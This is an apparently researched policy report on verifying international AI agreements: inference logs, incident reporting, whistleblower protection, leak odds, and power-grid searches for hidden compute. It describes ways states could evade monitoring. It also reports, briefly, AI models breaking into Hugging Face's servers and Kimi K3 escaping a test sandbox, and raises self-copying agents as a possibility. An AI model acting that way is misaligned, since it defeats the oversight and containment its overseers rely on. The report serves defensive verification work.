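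US companies already use Chinese open-weight models in their everyday business. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as a third user.

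Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so an inspector with access to all of Alibaba's sales records would not find Airbnb in them. Download counts are only slightly more useful. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1, which suggests less interest, but a downloaded copy can serve millions of people or never run at all. The companies that use the models have the best records. DoorDash evidently knows which models it runs. A law could require large companies to keep a list of their models, with a hash of each version and a note of every change, and a regulator could enforce it without Beijing's help.

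### Checking large-scale inference

If an agreement lets a company deploy a model widely only after the model passes certain tests, the verifier needs to know that the approved model produced the answers users received. The basic method is similar to checking training records. The company logs each request and answer, along with the model version, settings and random numbers used, and gives the verifier a hash of the log. The verifier chooses entries at random and checks them against a copy of the approved model on a computer that both sides guard.

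Checking a recorded answer takes much less computing than checking a training run, because a model writes an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one all at once. The verifier feeds in the question and the recorded answer and calculates, for every token, whether the approved model would have chosen it. Rounding differences between machines will occasionally change the choice when two tokens score almost equally, so the verifier has to tolerate a few mismatches. A different model would usually produce many more. Baker and colleagues outline ways of controlling the rounding differences so that another machine can reproduce the answer exactly.

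At two operations per parameter for each token, checking an exchange of 1,000 tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 1,000 = 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP

At the working rate, one check takes about a fifth of a second on one H100. If the company used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those answers, and would take about a minute of H100 time. Holding the weights would require at least nine H100s, but this is still far less hardware and time than the 1,000 chips and one month needed to check 300 segments of a large training run.

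The log may be incomplete, though. A company could record the approved model's answers and leave out everything that another model did. The verifier can test for this by posing as an ordinary customer, saving the answers and later looking for them in the log. One missing answer would expose a gap. This catches omissions in the public service but not a separate service for the army. For that, the verifier needs a device that hashes all traffic leaving the building, or an account of what all the chips did:

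most tokens possible = chips × seconds × operations per second ÷ 2N

N is again the number of parameters the model uses per token. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at the working rate could process about 140 trillion tokens with the same model. Real services produce far fewer, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If an operator logged 20 trillion tokens, the verifier would need to know how fast the service should run to tell whether the operator was honest but inefficient or had used half the cluster for something else.

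*Beyond Training* rates 20 methods of monitoring and controlling inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but the paper finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A deployer can lie about which model it is running or subvert the hardware meant to report it. The methods are much more useful against a dishonest customer of an honest cloud company.

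Nearly all of these checks would miss small deployments. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than the thousands that Baker and colleagues' scheme is meant to monitor. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would fit on three servers with eight B200 chips apiece. A hacking unit could keep those 24 chips in an office. Even a busy commercial service may need little hardware. If each of the 80,000 daily exchanges with Airbnb's assistant came to 1,000 tokens, the assistant would produce fewer than 1,000 tokens a second on average, which a single modern server could probably manage. A verifier can realistically check whether a country is running millions of AI agents, but not whether an intelligence agency is running a few hundred.

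### Incident reports where inspectors are refused

Governments that refuse inspections may still agree to report accidents, and the United States and China have already set up a channel for AI incidents. A report discloses much less than an inspection because it covers a single event and the reporting government chooses the wording. It can also reveal behavior that a test would miss, since it describes what a model did in real use with real tools.

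The main weakness is that whoever had the accident often decides whether to report it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. A treaty on early notification followed within months, and it is easier to trust because other countries can measure fallout that crosses their borders. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company also leaves evidence outside its developer's control, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers. But an agent that copies itself within its developer's data centre may leave none that outsiders can find.

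When a model is public, outside testers can supply some of the missing reports without waiting for the developer to disclose them. In August 2026 an American security firm, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The report is good evidence of what Kimi K3 can do, but it does not show whether similar escapes had happened at Moonshot, the model's developer.

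With two separate sources of reports, a verifier can estimate how many incidents neither has mentioned:

estimated total = developer's reports × outsiders' reports ÷ incidents on both lists

If a developer reported 12 incidents and outsiders reported 10, with four on both lists, the estimated total would be 30. The two lists contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 would be on neither list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But both the developer and outsiders are more likely to notice serious incidents, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate. The method would not work for secret deployments, because outsiders would have no list.

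A useful report would identify the exact model version, what the model had permission to do, what it did instead, and how someone noticed. The developer should also preserve the logs and immediately give the other side a hash of them. NIST has published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, but it has no power to impose them in the United States or abroad.

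A developer that expects a fine for every admission will admit less. Since the 1970s, American aviation has waived some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI agreement could similarly treat honest reports leniently and concealed incidents as breaches. Such a system might regularly produce useful warnings from companies with little to hide. It would do little about a government that deliberately hides a deployment, since that government would also decide what to report. A verifier should therefore use incident reports to choose what to ask about next, but should not count a lack of reports as evidence of compliance.

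## Getting evidence from insiders and intelligence services

If a government refuses to admit inspectors or let them install equipment, the people who work on its AI projects may be the best remaining source of evidence. A large secret training run needs engineers to run the code, technicians to maintain the chips, buyers to obtain them and managers to approve the spending, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore base three of their six layers of checks on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and intelligence services can work without the government's permission, but it is unclear how well either would work against a state that chooses its staff for loyalty and watches them closely.

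### How many people would know

Developers' published lists of contributors show roughly how many people work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3, and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini. A secret project could need fewer, since only 85 of the people named for GPT-4 were core contributors. But the lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

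The number of potential witnesses also depends on how the developer cheats. If it makes a false declaration, the researchers who did the work and the officials who ordered the lie would know. An undeclared training run in a known data centre would also involve the staff who manage the cluster. A hidden data centre would add construction crews, guards, equipment suppliers and accountants. A builder might know only that a windowless hall needed an unusually large amount of power, but that could be enough to help a satellite operator decide where to look.

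Fewer people may be involved as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train these systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. Someone could remove that behaviour, but would then be another potential witness. Small experiments already need few people or chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide.

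### How likely is a leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a group can keep a secret. If each of N people has the same small chance p of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose, the probability of at least one leak within t years is approximately

L = 1 − exp(−pNt)

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is about 4 in a million. For 1,000 people over two years, pNt is 0.008, so the chance of a leak is 0.8 per cent. The table shows how much the two-year result depends on p.

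| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p 60 times higher | p 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 per cent | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.8 per cent | 39 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 5,000 | 4 per cent | 91 per cent | 98 per cent |

Grimes's own formula differs slightly and gives 49 per cent instead of 56.

The lowest rate comes from PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, about six years after it began. Grimes deliberately erred towards a low rate by assuming that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would give a p 100 times higher. The rate 60 times higher comes from a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI, where Grimes counted 500 staff.

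The true rate could also be lower than any of these figures, because Grimes could use only secrets that had come out. All three of his cases were American, and an engineer in a police state has much more to fear than an FBI chemist. Grimes assumed that one leak is enough to expose the secret, whereas a foreign government might not believe a single engineer. The model is therefore no use for forecasting, but it shows why a state with something to hide would keep the group small and the project short.

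### Secret programmes that came to light

Insiders, exiles and spies have exposed several secret weapons programmes, usually after many years.

| Programme | Exposed by | Approximate time hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's underground plutonium plant at Dimona | Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, in 1986 | 20 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989 | 15 years |
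| Iran's uranium enrichment | An exiled opposition group, which named the Natanz site in 2002 | 17 years |
| Syria's nuclear reactor | Israeli intelligence, in 2007 | 6 years |

These figures need careful interpretation because governments often suspected more than the public knew. The United States had identified the Dimona reactor by 1960, and Vanunu's photographs mainly revealed what was beneath it. Construction at Natanz had begun only about two years before the exiles named it. Western services were probably already watching the site, and one of them may have given the exiles the information.

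The Soviet case suggests that a police state can keep leak rates very low. Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the biological weapons programme, had perhaps 30,000 staff. If the chance of exposure had reached one half after 15 years, the yearly chance of a leak per person (p) would be about 1.5 in a million, less than half of Grimes's lowest estimate. Many of the staff did not know the real purpose of their work, so the rate among those who did was higher. But a state could divide up the work on a secret AI project in the same way.

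Timing is a bigger problem for AI. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes less than ten months, so the developer could finish and copy the model long before anyone exposed the run. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the cases they could date. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, but half of them first reported it inside their own organisation. The sample consists of well-known, successful cases, most of them American, so reporting elsewhere may well be slower.

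### What intelligence services can collect

An intelligence service can recruit sources instead of waiting for volunteers. It can also intercept messages, break into computers and follow payments for chips. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as a secret project to find researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to rent. Relatively few people can do frontier research, plausibly tens of thousands worldwide, which makes a secret project easier to detect. If dozens of them stopped publishing and moved to the same province, a service would have good reason to investigate.

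Research methods are also hard to keep secret. RAND notes that they exist in people's heads as well as in code, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that future AI spies will act out of nationalism, for money, or from a belief that research should be open. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood intelligence services with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important.

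Scher nevertheless thinks that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave much physical trace. According to a comment on *Additional Research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began a year before an agreement, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. With an extrapolated world stock of 48 million H100-equivalents, that is between 48,000 and about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Even 48,000 would be enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The estimate is the group's own judgement about an imagined agreement, but it implies that a capable intelligence service could still miss a significant project.

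### Protection for AI staff

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The law gave him little protection, because American whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many dangerous uses of AI are legal.

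California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

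The main gap is in which employees are covered. The protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. A technician who noticed an undeclared training run would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the technician, but only for reporting a breach of the law. For the AI law's protections to apply, the danger must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues define as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

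The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions, all without giving their names. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches. If an employer dismisses them, it has to prove that it had another reason, which helps them considerably because retaliation is very hard to prove from outside the company.

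The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would therefore cover an OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would also cover contractors, which matters for an audit because contractors build and maintain many data centres.

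### Workers in a state that punishes disclosure

An engineer in Hangzhou could in principle write to the AI Office, but no European court could restore the engineer's job or prevent imprisonment in China. Even in Beri and Baker's mostly American sample, employers or others retaliated against between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers, and 13 per cent received death threats. Vanunu had left Israel before he spoke to a British newspaper, but Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, 11 of them in solitary confinement.

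Whistleblowers first need a safe way to leave the country. Scher proposes guaranteed asylum for them and their families, because a state can punish relatives who stay behind. Beri and Baker suggest using the American S visa, which is meant for foreign informants. But asylum helps only people who can leave, and in March 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

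Paying informants could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects as a result of their tips, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At the same rates, a €600 million fine under the AI Act would earn an informant €60–180 million, although the EU directive offers no rewards. This approach does not work for a secret government project, because nobody can collect a fine from it. A foreign verifier would need its own budget and a fixed scale of rewards. Money is probably not the main motive, since at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. In the notes to their treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues also expect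 that some people working on a secret project will be worried about the danger.

If states have agreed to checks, the verifier can ask to speak to staff directly. Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary encryption is no help to someone whose computer is compromised or whose room has a camera in it. They propose the following arrangement:

1. The verifier secures a small building near the developer's offices.
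2. The developer regularly sends all relevant staff there, for visits of equal length, so that a whistleblower does not stand out.
3. Each employee privately checks the parts of the developer's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see.
4. The verifier asks only questions that both sides have agreed on, which limits what it can learn about trade secrets.

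Interviewing 1,000 people for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about three months for one interviewer. Suppose 50 of them knew of a violation, and each had a 5 per cent chance of admitting it or contradicting the declaration. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent

This assumes that the 50 staff act independently. A state could coach them together or threaten their families, and the true chance might then be close to zero. The developer might also leave some of them off the list of relevant staff, so the verifier should compare that list with published papers and social media.

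Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by inspectors. In a police state, that oversight would largely defeat the interview's purpose. Before the Iraq war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. In the first weeks, the scientists whom the chemical and biological inspectors approached would speak only with an Iraqi official present, and the war began before any interviews abroad took place. The scientists' reluctance, like Iraq's obstruction of site visits, was not evidence of hidden weapons.

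Lie detectors would not solve this problem. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would fund research into better lie detection and use even weak signals to decide whom to investigate further. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. That seems the wiser view, since a police state would have many other uses for a reliable lie detector.

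### False tips and forged evidence

Asylum and rewards also attract people with false stories. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany began telling German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials, who code-named him Curveball, relied heavily on his reports without questioning him themselves, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the Security Council in February 2003. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories, and in 2011 the engineer admitted that he had lied.

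American analysts believed that other sources supported Curveball's account. One of those sources was a defector whom the Pentagon's intelligence agency had already labelled a fabricator, but the warning did not reach everyone who used the reports. A verifier that receives several tips about the same data centre should therefore check whether the sources know each other or have read the same article.

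Forged documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger also influenced the case for war, until the International Atomic Energy Agency identified them as fake in March 2003. A hostile government could plant fake training logs to provoke an inspection of a rival's best laboratory. It could also send inspectors a false whistleblower, then expose the fraud to discredit the next genuine one. AI makes convincing documents and photographs easier to produce, so a verifier should prefer claims that it can test against something physical, such as chip serial numbers or the location of a power cable.

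Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only for allegations the verifier can confirm independently. This removes most of the profit from lying, but it does not deter a government that plants evidence for political reasons. It may also leave an honest engineer unpaid if the host government refuses the inspection that would have confirmed the tip.

### Convincing other governments

An intelligence service that finds a hidden data centre may be unable to prove it to anyone else without exposing its sources. Publishing an intercepted message reveals which line is tapped, and publishing a document that only five people have seen can get the source killed. Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs of Syria's reactor from an official's computer, and Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007. The United States did not publish its evidence until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the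 site and put up a new building, and international inspectors took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

Faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons has made governments harder to convince. In early 2022 the United States published unusually detailed intelligence about Russia's plan to invade Ukraine, but several of its allies doubted it until the invasion began. China would have even less reason to trust an American accusation about a third country's data centre.

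The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues would create a special division to collect intelligence from all the parties and keep its origins secret. Services would share their best material only if they trusted the division not to leak, which would be hard because their rivals would staff it. Baker and colleagues point out that smaller countries might not need to see the evidence. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would watch the other closely out of self-interest, and a third country could rely on that rivalry. But if one accused the other and the other denied it, the third country would still have to decide whom to believe.

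A service can avoid some of these difficulties by using its secrets only to decide where others should look. If an agreement allows visits, inspectors can go to the site and collect evidence they are free to publish. If inspectors cannot visit, the service can direct independent researchers to commercial satellite images of the building, which anyone can check, without explaining how it found the site.

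## Combining the evidence and judging what a regime can catch

A warm building in a satellite image, a gap in the chip records or a rumour from an engineer proves little by itself. A verifier has to weigh such findings together and reach a conclusion before the model is finished.

### How much several methods add

Baker and colleagues arrange their checks in six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chip, taps on the network, and external sensors such as power meters, backed by re-execution of declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four goals of an audit, so that the others still work if one fails. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because a determined state can get around them, though doing so may create new witnesses. For example,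 a state that hid a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one there.

The gain from combining methods depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose three methods would catch a violation with probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 per cent. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 79 per cent

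If the three methods fail in the same cases, the two weaker ones catch only cheats the strongest would have caught anyway, and the total detection rate stays at 50 per cent.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems too generous for hidden clusters. The technical layers would deal with these through chips or sealed servers that block forbidden work, and records of each chip from factory to destruction. Chips sold before an agreement may have none of these protections, so a cheat who collects old chips could defeat all three technical layers at once. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can also fail together if the state has frightened the staff. But some layers do protect others. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that changing an existing chip design normally requires approval from several people, any of whom might talk.

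Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites, about 3 per cent of honest sites will set off at least one alarm. Requiring alarms from two methods would cut this to about 0.03 per cent, but would also cut the chance of detection from 79 to 35 per cent. It makes more sense to investigate after one alarm and to accuse only after a second.

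### Detection in time

Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of "significant quantities" of material, as Panda and McKeon note, rather than trying to account for every gram. For plutonium a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month. Nobody has agreed on equivalent figures for AI. The quantity could be the amount of computation the rules forbid. The deadline would be the day the developer finishes the model and copies it, because inspectors who arrive later can seize the chips but cannot be sure they have found every copy.

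The verifier also needs time to confirm an alarm and respond:

time of first alarm + time to confirm + time to act < time when the model is finished

A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes about 290 days. If confirmation takes 60 days and stopping the run takes another 30, inspectors have to detect it by day 200 to stop it before it finishes. A method with a 50 per cent chance of detecting the run over the full 290 days has only a 38 per cent chance of detecting it by then, assuming a constant detection rate. Power meters could be much quicker at a known data centre, but inspectors would have no meters at a hidden one.

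A cheat cannot simply train more slowly on fewer chips to stay inconspicuous, because technology moves on. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A developer planning a run longer than T would do better to wait and start with improved technology. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Under a strict treaty that slowed all three, it would be about two years. An agreement that slows progress would therefore give inspectors more time, though it would let a patient cheat use fewer chips.

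### One hidden run under three kinds of access

In an invented example, a government secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s in a converted factory. It spends a year collecting the chips and fitting out the building, then trains for 290 days, and about 200 people know about the project. The probabilities in the table below are also invented, and are there only to show how a verifier might reason.

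Without access, a foreign government has to rely on satellites, trade records and spies. The site would draw between 10 and 16 megawatts (MW). *How to Catch a GPU* considers satellites reliable at this size if nobody tries to hide the site, but it relies on a single test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed the smaller ones. The paper concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are actively concealed. It also expects that about a million of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 will still have no known owner, a hundred times as many as this cheat needs. A spy might hear of the purchases months before training began. The most likely result is a suspicion that the suspected government can deny.

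Conditional access adds little, because this model is not on sale. A protected reporting channel slightly raises the chance that an employee will talk. If the developer later sells the model, a regulator may notice that it is far better than its declared training would explain, but the model will already be finished.

Under agreed access, inspectors can compare chip records with the chips they find, interview staff and read electricity meters. The factory's power use would rise within weeks of the chips being switched on, but the rise could go unnoticed if the factory already used enough power. Parshall assumes that a site must use at least five times as much power as the chips to hide them. In the United States, about 50 industrial sites could hide 20,000 H100s this way, and fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048. The number that could hide 10,000 is between those figures, so inspectors could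 visit all of them within a year, and finding the chips would be conclusive.

Parshall's estimates assume that the grid data are genuine. If the government itself is cheating, its utility may supply false readings, so the table gives power records and visits only an even chance of success.

| Access | Assumed chance that each method raises suspicion before training ends | Combined, if independent | Combined, if they fail together | Early enough to act, if independent |
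|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Satellites and intelligence 20%; staff 5% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Conditional | Satellites and intelligence 20%; staff 10% | 28% | 20% | 21% |
| Agreed | Satellites and intelligence 20%; staff 20%; chip records 40%; power records and visits 50% | 81% | 50% | 76% |

The last column assumes that suspicion can arise at a steady rate from the first day of preparations, and that confirming it and acting on it take three months under an agreement and six months otherwise. Other assumptions would change the figures, but only very different ones would make conditional access much use against a hidden site.

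A regime does not have to catch every cheat to deter most of them. Parshall cites a result from the theory of inspections, in which cheating pays only if

P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

With a 76 per cent chance of being caught, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than about three times the penalty. If the chance is 18 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than four and a half times the gain to deter cheating. A government that expected a lasting military advantage from its model might value the gain above any penalty that other states could impose.

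A cheat facing inspections might split the run across many small sites instead. Parshall calculates that 131 sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^26 FLOP in two years, if the chips ran about twice as fast as the working rate used here. Each site would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as about 20 American homes, and would need to be hidden inside a larger business. About 235,000 sites in the United States could host one. Inspectors visiting these at random would need about 2,650 visits a year, or about 6,700 in a less favourable case, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the cheat's sites within the two years. OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Buying more chips to finish sooner would hardly help the cheat, because random inspectors have roughly the same chance of finding twice as many sites that run for half as long.

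The calculation assumes that inspectors never overlook chips in a building they visit. If they missed half of the chips, they would need about twice as many visits. Some practical evidence suggests that utilities can find hidden loads this small. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing about as much as a 16-chip installation. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. But BC Hydro owned the network and was losing money to the thieves, whereas a utility ordered to protect a secret state project would have a strong incentive not to look.

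### Judging an ambiguous finding

Suppose meter records show a building that draws the same power day and night, and an informant says that it contains AI chips. Cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, each more costly than the last:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both sides. An owner who claims to mine cryptocurrency can prove it quickly, because outsiders can check the results.
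2. It investigates the particular site or company more closely, with extra interviews and samples. If the agreement allows challenge inspections, this is the time to seek one.
3. It asks for more intrusive checks than the rules normally allow. A test on secure hardware might release several pages of results instead of a simple pass or fail, at some risk to trade secrets.
4. In an emergency, it demands that the country turn off some or all of its declared clusters while the investigation continues.
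5. The other parties impose part of the penalty for a proven violation, so that a cheat cannot profit from a series of doubtful cases.

The fourth step is expensive and would not stop a hidden cluster from running. It is useful mainly when inspectors already know about the suspected data centre.

The verifier can use odds to track the strength of its case between steps. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 20 probability that the country has a hidden cluster, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the meter reading is ten times as likely if there is a cluster as if there isn't, and that the informant's report is five times as likely. If the informant knew nothing of the meter data, the two findings together multiply the odds by 50, to about 2.6 to 1. That is a probability of about 72 per cent, which justifies an inspection but hardly an accusation.

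Suppose the government now refuses to let inspectors in. Without an agreement, many innocent governments would refuse too. If guilty ones refuse 90 per cent of the time and innocent ones 60 per cent, the refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 80 per cent. If a treaty protects secrets well enough that innocent governments refuse only 10 per cent of the time, the same refusal multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to 96 per cent. Treating refusal as guilt, which would have failed in Iraq, is therefore only as reliable as the treaty's protection of honest states' secrets.

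Governments will also start from different levels of suspicion. A government that began at 1 in 200 would reach only 69 per cent on the same evidence that took the first government to 96 per cent, so it matters who judges. In the nuclear case, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports what it has found and mostly leaves the response to states, usually through the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so the council could not be expected to act against either. A technical body could still publish its findings and reasons separately from any decision on penalties, so other governments could check the reasoning even if the accused blocked a response.

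Even after a violation is proven, it may be unclear whether a cloud company, its customer, or a government behind either was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice first. A government that reports an offending company has a much stronger claim to innocence than one that stays silent about a large data centre on its territory.

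### Costs and preparation

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could also be ready to trace the money behind secret AI projects in less than a year. Checks on what chips compute will take longer. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that states cannot yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Rodriguez and Cox give a price for the hardware in their summary of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to verify each other's AI projects.

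| Method | Preparation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little | Relatively low |
| Tracing payments for chips and equipment | Under a year | No estimate |
| Random visits to sites that use a lot of power | Access to meter records and trained inspectors | 2,650–6,700 visits a year in a country like the United States |
| Verification hardware in data centres | Up to five years | Billions of dollars at first, then perhaps 0.1–1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre |
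| Replacing 4 million H100s with insecure features | Years | $120 billion |

At those rates, the owner of a $10 billion data centre would pay between $10 million and $100 million for verification, which should be too little to stop anyone building it. Research spending has been much smaller. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for sealed monitoring devices beside the chip (FlexHEGs), and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally. They recommend starting with pilot projects, then having expert teams such as intelligence agencies attack the prototypes before mass production begins.

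A narrower rule would take less work to check. If states agreed only to limit how many AI chips each of them owned, inspectors would have to count chips and look for hidden ones, but could ignore what the chips computed. To check a promise to serve customers with a particular model, inspectors need only proof that this model produced the answers. Rules that forbid something everywhere take the most work, because inspectors must account for all the computing that might have broken them.

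### The dispute over feasibility

Some writers think the techniques are nearly good enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. It compares an unapproved training run with trying to take off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for a known data centre full of inspectors, but not for one the inspectors don't know about.

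Harack and colleagues are more careful. They deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can split training among many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. They still find that simple monitoring devices in each data centre and a jointly secured facility for checking confidential material could make data-centre rules verifiable within a few years. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because weapons move around and no army wants to open them to inspection.

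The report's assumptions are pessimistic about the technology but optimistic about the politics, since the "serious effort" has to come from governments that have so far agreed only to talk. Five years from the report's publication in 2025 would be 2030. The first assumption, that training works almost as well on small clusters, also makes the search for hidden sites harder than the report's conclusion suggests, because small data centres would have to be found and fitted with monitoring devices too.

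The strictest plan in the debate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. States would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored buildings, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or undermines verification. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, and members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting a project. The restrictions might last for decades, until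 researchers had a long record of making AI systems safe.

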